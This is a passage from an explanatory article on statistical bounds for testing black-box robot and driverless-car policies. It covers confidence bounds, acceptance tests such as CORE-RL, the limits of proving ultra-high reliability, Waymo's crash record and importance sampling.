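| Independent resets, finitely many states and a known minimum transition probability | Upper and lower bounds on probabilities without a deadline | The robot may have to revisit the same states hundreds of times |
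| Reset, deterministic behaviour, finitely many inputs and a known limit on the number of states | Whether safety and liveness properties hold, through black-box checking | The number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of extra states |
| Known smoothness and no noise | Safety from every starting point in a region, from a grid of tests | The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and abrupt switches break the assumption |

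## What do repeated trials guarantee?

Each run of a black-box policy with a deadline is like a toss of a biased coin, provided the evaluator resets the robot to the same conditions every time. The evaluator can then use the statistics of coin tosses to calculate a limit on the robot's success probability from the number of runs and successes.

### Success probability and confidence level

The result might be "with 95% confidence, the robot succeeds in at least 80% of runs". The 80% is a lower bound on the robot's success rate, and the procedure that produced it gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. If a thousand evaluators each tested a different robot this way, about 950 or more would get a true bound, and the rest would overrate their robots. No evaluator can tell from the data which group they are in.

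The 95% is the confidence level of the bound, not the chance that the robot works. Raising it to 99% lowers the bound on the success rate computed from the same runs, but the robot's performance doesn't change.

### The exact bound for 45 successes in 50 runs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The observed rate is 90%, but a worse robot could have been lucky. A robot with a true success probability of 75% would do this well or better in about 0.7% of such tests. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the success probability at which a result this good or better has a chance of exactly 5%:

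$$\sum_{i=45}^{50}\binom{50}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{50-i} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.801.$$

Whatever the true success probability, the lower bound exceeds it only when the robot gets a result that it had less than a 5% chance of matching or beating. This happens in at most 5% of tests, so the bound is true in at least 95% of them. An evaluator who also wants an upper bound has to split the 5% between the two ends, which gives a range from 78.2% to 96.7%. The exact intervals for the two VIPARS missions were two-sided ranges of this kind.

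| Successes | Lower bound, 90% confidence | Lower bound, 95% confidence | Lower bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| 450 of 500 | 88.1% | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| 4,500 of 5,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.0% |

A common shortcut uses a normal approximation instead of the exact calculation. For 45 successes in 50 runs, it gives a lower bound on the success rate of 83% instead of 80.1%. The approximation is least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and people want most robots to have a rate close to 1.

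The exact bound also requires the evaluator to choose the number of runs in advance. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) advise writing a test plan before the first run. They warn against continuing until enough runs have gone well, and against letting conditions change during testing, for example by testing a camera-guided robot while the sun sets.

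### Bounding the whole distribution

If the evaluator also records how far from B the robot stops, the runs give a bound on the entire distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability of stopping within $x$ metres of B, and let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ recorded runs that did so. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that

$$P\Bigl(\sup_x |F_n(x) - F(x)| \le \varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

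For 50 runs and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.19. If 60% of the recorded runs ended within 0.3 m of B, the true probability is between 41% and 79%. The same margin applies to all distances at once, so the evaluator can choose a distance after seeing the results.

This freedom makes the bound weaker at any one distance. Suppose 45 of the 50 runs ended within 0.5 m. An evaluator who needs only a lower limit on $F$ can use a slightly smaller margin of 0.17 and conclude that the robot stops within 0.5 m in at least 73% of runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound gives 80% from the same data, but it is valid only if the evaluator chose 0.5 m beforehand. Narrowing the two-sided margin to 0.05 would take about 740 runs.

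The DKW bound is weakest for rare, severe failures. Even if all 50 runs ended within 1 m of B, it allows up to 17% of future runs to end anywhere.

### The mean and the worst runs

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) collects bounds for the mean cost, the VaR, the CVaR and the probability of failure. The bounds require only the costs of independent simulated runs and a simulator that matches reality.

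The evaluator can use the second highest of the 50 costs as an upper bound on the VaR at the 10% level, with 95% confidence. The VaR could be higher than that only if at least 49 of the 50 runs avoided the worst tenth of outcomes, and the chance of that is 3.4%.

The mean is harder to bound, because a robot could have an enormous cost in one run out of a million, and 50 runs would almost certainly not include that run. The evaluator therefore has to know a ceiling that the cost can never exceed. The method replaces the lowest 17% of the recorded cost distribution with the ceiling value. Suppose the robot misses B by 0.2 m in 45 runs and by 10 m in the other five, for an average of 1.18 m. If walls keep every miss below 20 m, the bound on the mean is 4.6 m. If the robot could drive up to a kilometre away, the bound is 174 m. With fewer than about 150 runs, the bound on the CVaR at the 10%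 level is just the ceiling.

Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on animal-like robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies were fixed lists of commands, and the starting positions were random. They computed each bound from 100 runs, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with a value estimated from 10,000 runs. All four bounds held in at least 80% of the repetitions, which was the chosen confidence level. The bounds on the VaR and the probability of failure were close to the true values, while those on the mean and the CVaR were rather loose.

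They also used the bounds as acceptance tests. One test required a simulated four-legged robot to keep its body at the right height in at least 70% of runs, and used ten runs at 80% confidence. By their formula, a policy passes if at most one run fails. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 70% passes about 15% of the time, so the test rarely accepts a bad policy. But a policy with a success rate of 80%, which meets the requirement, passes only 38% of the time. The confidence level limits how often the test accepts bad policies, but rejecting fewer good ones at the same confidence level requires more runs.

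### Policies that learned by imitation

The 2024 paper applies these ideas to neural networks that learn to control robot arms from human demonstrations. Researchers often test such policies on real hardware with fewer than 50 runs, because each run takes time and someone has to reset the scene.

For success rates, Vincent and colleagues used a less common bound that is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's. Because successes come in whole numbers, the Clopper-Pearson bound usually holds in more than the stated 95% of tests. They remove this excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 45 successes in 50 runs, this gives a bound between 80.1% and 82.6%, depending on the random number. The bound holds in exactly 95% of tests, but two evaluators with identical records can issue different certificates, which a regulator may not like. For whole distributions,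 they replaced the DKW formula with an exact calculation, which at 50 runs reduces the one-sided margin only from about 0.173 to 0.170.

They tested five policies in simulation, each on its own task, such as lifting a cube or hanging up a tool, after changing some of the colours in the scene. For each task they computed 100 bounds from 40 runs each and compared them with the results of 1,000 further runs. At a nominal 95% confidence, the success bound held in 90 to 97 of the 100 cases, depending on the task, and the distribution bound in 91 to 97. The lowest result, 90, is consistent with the theory, because even if the bound holds 95% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of five tasks will score 90 or lower. The plain averages of 40 runs, which many papers report, were too optimistic about half the time.

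One policy tested on hardware had learned, with nothing else on the table, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, so its success probability was at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the first setting. A lower bound can't prove that the policy is bad in the second setting, but an upper bound from the same runs would easily show it.

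### A task the robot has never tried

Fifty runs of one task give no information about another. If the robot must handle many tasks, such as different warehouses or loads, the evaluator can test the policy on a random sample of them. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) turns such tests into a guarantee for a new task from the same distribution.

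The evaluator sees only some of the tasks and only some runs of each, and both limits introduce error. A simplified version of the argument deals with these two sources of error in turn. Suppose the evaluator samples 200 warehouses, runs the robot 1,000 times in each, and wants to know in how many warehouses its success probability is at least 90%. For each warehouse, a Clopper-Pearson lower bound with 99.99% confidence is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, so by Boole's inequality the chance that any of the 200 bounds is wrong is at most 2%. Say 190 warehouses have a bound of at least 90%, which takes about 935 successes in 1,000 runs for each. The evaluator then counts each of these warehouses as a success, giving 190 successes in 200 trials, and applies Clopper-Pearson again with an allowed error of 3%. The two errors total at most 5%, so with 95% confidence the robot would succeed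 at least 90% of the time in at least 91% of all such warehouses.

Schnitzer and colleagues get better bounds by allowing for a few of the individual bounds being wrong. They tested their method on a grid world, two simulated walking or running robots, and a robot that had to visit zones in a given order. In every case the guarantee was below the success measured from ten million runs, as it should be, and usually close to it.

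The guarantee has two levels, and merging them loses information. In the example, the robot's first run in a new warehouse succeeds with probability at least $0.91 \times 0.9$, or about 82%. But the failures could be spread evenly across warehouses or concentrated in a few where the robot never works, and the difference matters to an operator who has to pick one warehouse. Even an evaluator who wants only the 82% figure cannot validly pool all 200,000 runs and apply Clopper-Pearson once, because runs in the same warehouse share its floor and lighting and so are not independent draws of a new warehouse and a run.

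### Is the new policy better than the old one?

Researchers more often want to compare two policies than to certify one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms often use only 10 to 60 runs, and that many papers don't say whether the differences they found are statistically valid. About a dozen runs of each policy are enough to distinguish a success rate of 82% from one of 35%. For 55% and 45%, a standard test needs about 300 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

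One way to compare two policies is to bound the performance of each separately. In the 2024 paper, Vincent and colleagues did this with published results for the policies RT-2 and VC-1. They computed a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each with 97.5% confidence, so both bounds hold with at least 95% confidence. The lower bound for RT-2 was above the upper bound for VC-1 in all three groups of tasks, so RT-2 was better in each.

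Nobody knows in advance how large the difference is, so evaluators benefit from being able to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence bounds don't allow this, because someone who recomputes a 95% bound after every run, with no limit on the number of runs, will eventually get a false one, however bad the policy is. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accounting for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives a sequential test for success rates, and Snyder and colleagues extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that the robot completed.

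Their test, N-SCORE, works like a bet. The evaluator runs both policies once per round and keeps a running figure $X$, which starts at 1:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr).$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two scores, and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the evaluator sets using earlier rounds only. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $X$ does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test lasts. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. With a constant stake of one half, $X$ reaches 20 after eight rounds in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, if the reverse never happens.

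On data from more than 4,500 hardware runs and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. Part of the reduction came from the finer scores, which can distinguish between two policies that both always fail.

### Testing many policies at once

A bound with 95% confidence may be wrong one time in twenty, so an evaluator who computes many of them should expect some to be wrong. The risk is greatest when the evaluator then picks the best result. In the 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues imagine an evaluator who tests 100 policies, unaware that they are identical, and chooses the one with the best bound. That bound comes from the luckiest set of runs, and because the policies are identical, it is false if any of the 100 bounds is false. If each bound is true with probability exactly 95%, all 100 are true with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%,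 so the chosen bound is almost certainly false.

The remedy is to demand more confidence from each bound. For $m$ bounds and a total error of $\delta$, there are two usual corrections:

$$\delta_{\text{Bonferroni}} = \frac{\delta}{m}, \qquad \delta_{\text{Šidák}} = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

The Šidák correction is slightly less strict but needs independent runs for each policy. The Bonferroni correction applies Boole's inequality again and works even if the evaluator tests every policy in the same set of random environments. With 100 policies, either correction lowers the 95% bound on the success rate from 80% to 69% for a policy that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs.

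They showed that the correction matters in practice by simulating a robot hand that had to flip an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each of 20 plans 30 times, picked the one with the lowest VaR bound, and repeated the whole experiment 500 times. At a nominal 80% confidence, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan was wrong more than 20% of the time, while the corrected bound was wrong no more than 20% of the time. An evaluator can also avoid the need for the correction by choosing a policy with one set of runs and computing its bound from a fresh set.

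The comparison of RT-2 and VC-1 covers three groups of tasks, with 95% confidence in the result for each group, so the claim that RT-2 is better in all three has a guaranteed confidence of only 85%.

### CORE-RL, a complete acceptance test

In *CORE-RL* (October 2026), GS, Ravi and colleagues combine most of these tools in a procedure for a customer who buys a black-box policy from a vendor. They tried it on three simulated tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run within a speed limit, and in PointGoal and CarGoal, a simple robot and a car have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained four policies themselves and then treated them as black boxes. Two used standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and two used "Lagrangian" versions that also penalise unsafe behaviour.

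A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or its safety costs total more than 100. GS and colleagues add random noise to what the policy senses and to the actions it sends, scaled to the range of each sensor and actuator. They combine three levels of sensing noise with three levels of actuation noise and run each policy 10,000 times in each of the nine settings. A policy passes in a setting if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. They use the Bonferroni correction so that the confidence level is 90% for all nine settings together.

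| Task and policy | Noise | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | None | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ant, TRPO | Sensors, 0.05 | 93.6% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | Sensors and actuators, 0.10 | 63.1% | 15.1% | 68.2% |
| CarGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |

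The results for the TRPO policy in Ant are a good argument for counting both kinds of failure. A customer who looked only at the goal would have accepted a policy that broke the safety limit in nearly every run. With noisy sensors, the policy almost always misses the goal but never exceeds its safety budget, probably because the robot can hardly run and so stays under the speed limit.

The best PointGoal policy failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, with an upper bound of 3.3%, so it passed. Under the strongest Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, it failed in 68% of runs. Nearly all of the increase came from noise in the sensors. With the same noise in the actuators alone, the policy failed in 3.0% of runs and passed again.

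These failure bounds are sound for the simulated conditions, but the accompanying guarantee on reward is nearly useless in PointGoal. The PPO policy there had a mean reward of about 26 with slight actuator noise, and GS and colleagues report a lower bound of about −274. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin that grows with the range of possible rewards:

$$\text{lower bound} = \text{mean} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}.$$

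With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta' = 0.1/9$, the square root is 0.015, so a margin of 300 implies that GS and colleagues assumed a range $b-a$ of about 20,000. At that range, a margin of 1 would take about 900 million runs. If the customer could show that rewards always lie within a range of 100, the existing runs would give a margin of 1.5. In Ant, where the best policy's mean reward is about 2,863, a margin of 300 is tolerable. GS and colleagues also describe the bound as the minimum reward that the policy would receive, but it applies to the mean, and single runs can fall below it.

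Their safety condition is also weaker than it sounds. "The total cost never exceeds 100" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because accumulated costs can't be undone. But a robot can enter a hazard repeatedly and still count as safe if it stays within this budget. GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25 and tested them with a budget of 100, and the choice of budget strongly affects the results. For the best PointGoal policy under mild perturbations, the upper bound on failure averages 3.3% with a budget of 100, 20% with 50 and 48% with 25.

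The CarGoal policy shows how much a verdict near the threshold depends on statistical choices. Without noise, it failed in 4.6% of runs. If this had been the only setting tested, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 4.9% and it would have passed. Correcting for nine settings raised the bound to 5.1%, so it failed the test. It passed in two settings with added actuator noise, where its measured failure rate was slightly lower. The noise almost certainly did not make it safer, since chance could explain the differences between these failure rates.

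The correction also covers less than the whole study. GS and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a policy and a type of disturbance, each with 9 to 15 settings, and made a separate 90% guarantee for each combination. On average, about five of the 52 could contain a false bound without violating any of these guarantees. A customer who wants to pick the best of the four policies needs a stricter correction. One that covers all 516 bounds together would raise the limit for the best PointGoal policy only from 3.3% to about 3.5%.

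GS and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the set of conditions in which a policy passes, and they describe this set as a certified region. But the bounds hold only at the tested settings. The best Ant policy fails in 0.8% of runs without noise and in 13% with Gaussian actuator noise of 0.05. Its failure rate crosses the 5% limit somewhere between those settings, but the tests do not show where.

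They suggest saving runs by starting with a small number and adding more while a pass still looks possible. Vincent and colleagues warn against checking repeatedly like this with the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound. A customer who checks at five stages gives a bad policy five chances to pass, each with a probability of up to 10%. A sequential test would allow the customer to save runs while keeping the guarantee valid.

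Their attack tests are the least convincing part. They altered the sensor readings and actions by bounded amounts chosen to do harm, and the best PointGoal policy still failed in only about 3% of runs, even at the highest attack level of 0.06. Uniform random noise at a sensor level of 0.05 made the same policy fail in 25% of runs. A capable attacker should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, so either the attack was weak or its levels were on a smaller scale. Either way, the 10,000 runs bound the probability of failure only under this attack, and a real attacker could use a different one.

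## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

To pass the CORE-RL test, a policy could fail in at most 5% of runs. That rate would be far too high for an airliner or a car. The failures people fear most in aircraft and cars are so rare that an evaluator may see none during testing, and must then work out how high the true failure rate could still be.

### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose a policy fails each run with probability $p$, the runs are independent, and all $n$ of them succeed. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

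$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 test runs produce no failures, they support the claim that the policy fails in at most 1% of runs, and 3,000 runs without a failure support a limit of 0.1%. These limits come from the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures. For a system that runs continuously, $t$ hours without a failure support a failure rate of at most $3/t$ per hour.

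A policy that fails once in $n$ runs on average still has a 37% chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure. One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and a second raises it to $6.3/n$. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, which lowers the bound to $0.7/n$. But a component whose failure rate equals that bound would pass half of such tests.

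### One failure in a billion hours

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most frequently quoted requirement for very reliable computers comes from civil aviation and allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They don't think this is excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

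By the rule above, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached the same conclusion in 1993 for a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. If a system only just met it, 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

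They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix do not automatically count as evidence for the new version.

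The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so they saw no hope of using this shortcut for one.

Computers have since become much faster. A thousand of them, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would cover three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulated testing on this scale is now feasible. They argue that the main doubts then concern the test equipment, including the program that classifies each run as a success or failure. If that program fails to detect a certain kind of crash, three billion hours of simulation will not reveal it. They still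 think their original message is valid, but they reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that others have attributed to them. How much an evaluator can establish depends on the system and the testing budget.

### What redundancy and earlier evidence can add

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spares, and they can try the same with software. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. It then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability

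$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this is three in a trillion. An evaluator could support that figure with only the three million clean runs needed to establish $p$, unless the three versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If they always do, the system still fails once in a million inputs.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Learned policies trained on the same data have another reason to fail together, because none of them was trained on the situations missing from that data.

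Separate versions improved reliability in the experiments, but nobody can measure the improvement at the level aviation needs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. If it instead failed once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

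Evidence from before the test can also help. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer with no initial opinion, they derive

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours} \mid t_0 \text{ clean hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. To give it a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, the observer would have had to start with a chance already close to 50%, so the test would have added almost nothing.

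A developer's track record adds little too. If all ten of its earlier systems met the standard, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the surroundings so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time never put the failure rate of safety software below once in 10,000 demands, so separate mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection.

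Prior evidence is more useful when the target is less extreme. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider an assessor who wants to show that a driverless car's rate of fatal failures per mile is below $p$. Before any road test, the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the car meets a much stricter goal, $\varepsilon$. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts the rate at $\varepsilon$ if the car meets the goal and only just above $p$ if it does not. After $n$ clean miles, the assessor's belief that the rate is below $p$ is then

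$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Let $p$ be the death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let $\varepsilon$ be a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts 90% sure that a system's death rate is at most $\varepsilon$ needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that it is at most $p$, because the miles have to raise the odds only from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs 476 million. The $3/n$ rule, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 275 million. The comparison is rough because the rule's 95% is a confidence level, while the assessor's is a degree of belief. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the assessor started with no evidence for one.

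The $3/n$ rule still applies to a learned policy because it depends only on test results, but the prior evidence is weaker. Zhao and colleagues point out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance from a system's design, so testing in operation matters more. They suggest that an assessor's initial 90% confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, if engineers can verify it by conventional means.

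### 271 million miles without a driver

Human drivers set a much lower standard than aviation does. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours. Even so, Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at that speed would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release through test-driving alone.

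Developers released them anyway, and the largest record now comes from paying passengers. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these counts:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Driverless cars | Reduction |
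|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small number, but the difference from 58 is too large to be due to chance. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

The human benchmark is easier to dispute than the arithmetic. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes upwards, but not the one for serious crashes. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, and Waymo's largest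 reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was 96%, at intersections. The company also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The institute judged which of Waymo's crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. There were 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Austin was an exception, with a crash rate 4% above the human one,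 but the sample there was small. The study used about 50 million miles, driven from 2021 to 2024 according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

### Deaths, new software and new cities

At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of causing at most one. So even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that the fleet was safer. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries. It also advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary widely from place to place.

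The reduction in serious crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same percentage. Driverless cars eliminate drunk and drowsy driving, which are common causes of fatal crashes, but they could also have rare kinds of crashes that human drivers don't.

The 11 billion miles are needed only if the improvement is small. If driverless cars cause 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is below the national one. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in early 2028.

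However, those miles would not all belong to one policy. Waymo's record combines every software release since the service began, so it describes average performance over several years. Suppose a new release drove 50 million miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance, so the release's rate would be at most 28% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. After only 5 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound would be 2.8 times the human rate. A release that was somewhat worse than its predecessor could therefore run for a long time before its own crashes revealed the difference, and the combined record would hardly change. Waymo says it approves each release through a separate safety process that does not rely on the crash record.

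Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from one version of a driving system can carry over to the next. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the next version is no worse. The new version then needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first version needed, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the first version but knows only that the second is probably no worse.

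The same calculation applies to a new city. Waymo's figures come from parts of five American metropolitan areas, none with much snow, and exclude motorways. The company adjusts the human benchmark to match the districts where its cars drive most, so choosing easy districts would not by itself make the cars compare well with human drivers. But the adjustment cannot show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

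Developers usually start with a few cars and expand the fleet as clean miles accumulate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". It works because bounding the risk over a short horizon takes much less evidence than over a long one. After 60 million clean miles, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the chance of a failure in the next million miles, as long as the software and conditions stay the same.

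Bootstrapping also depends on detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. It shows that an assessor can become dangerously optimistic if the log counts these mistakes without recording which kind each one was, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

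### Searching for failures in simulation

Evaluators can simulate rare crashes instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the crashes that kill people now, but none of the simulations started from a crash that only a driverless car would cause.

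Evaluators can use adaptive stress testing to find new kinds of failure. An ordinary simulation draws sensor errors and other disturbances at their natural frequencies, so rare failures remain rare. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm, often a reinforcement-learning one, chooses the disturbances. It receives a reward when the policy fails and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so over many runs it learns to produce the most likely failures it can find. For example, if sensor errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, two successive errors of 15 cm are about 33 times as likely as one of 25 cm followed by none. If both sequences cause a collision, the first receives a smaller penalty, so the search favors it. The algorithm needs only the outcome of each run, so it can treat the policy as a black box.

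The search produces examples of failure, which help engineers fix the policy, but no failure rate. If the policy fails in half of the simulated runs, that is because the search was designed to make it fail. If the search finds no failures, the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply, because the runs were not drawn at random from the conditions of use.

Importance sampling does give a probability. The evaluator draws the disturbances $x$ from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, in place of the natural distribution $p$, and then corrects for the change by giving each failure a weight:

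$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ causes a failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If a disturbance is a thousand times more common under $q$ than in reality, a failure it causes counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the corridor robot has this same sensor but follows a more cautious rule, advancing only when the sensor reads 29 cm or more. When it is 4 cm from a box, it hits the box if the sensor overestimates the gap by at least 25 cm, which happens about once in 3.5 million readings. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% would take about 350 million ordinary simulated readings. The evaluator can instead simulate errors centred on 25 cm, so that half of them cause a collision, and weight each collision by $e^{12.5-x}$, where $x$ is the error in cm. The weight is about 0.0000037 at 25 cm. About 570 readings then give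 the same precision.

This works only if the evaluator knows the natural distribution and chooses a $q$ that covers every way of failing. Suppose the sensor also has a fault that makes it return its maximum range once in 100,000 readings, whatever is in front of it. The simulator includes this fault, but the evaluator hasn't thought of it and makes only the ordinary errors larger. The 570 readings have a 0.6% chance of including the fault, so the evaluator will almost certainly report a collision probability of about one in 3.5 million, when the true figure is about 36 times higher. The standard error won't show the mistake, because it is calculated from the same 570 readings.

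Taking more readings of the same kind is inefficient, and it doesn't help at all if $q$ excludes the fault. Running some ordinary simulations as well is a sensible precaution. By the $3/n$ rule, 300,000 of them would have a 95% chance of revealing this fault, but a fault that occurs once in a billion readings would require three billion.

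## Does a guarantee survive a change of conditions?

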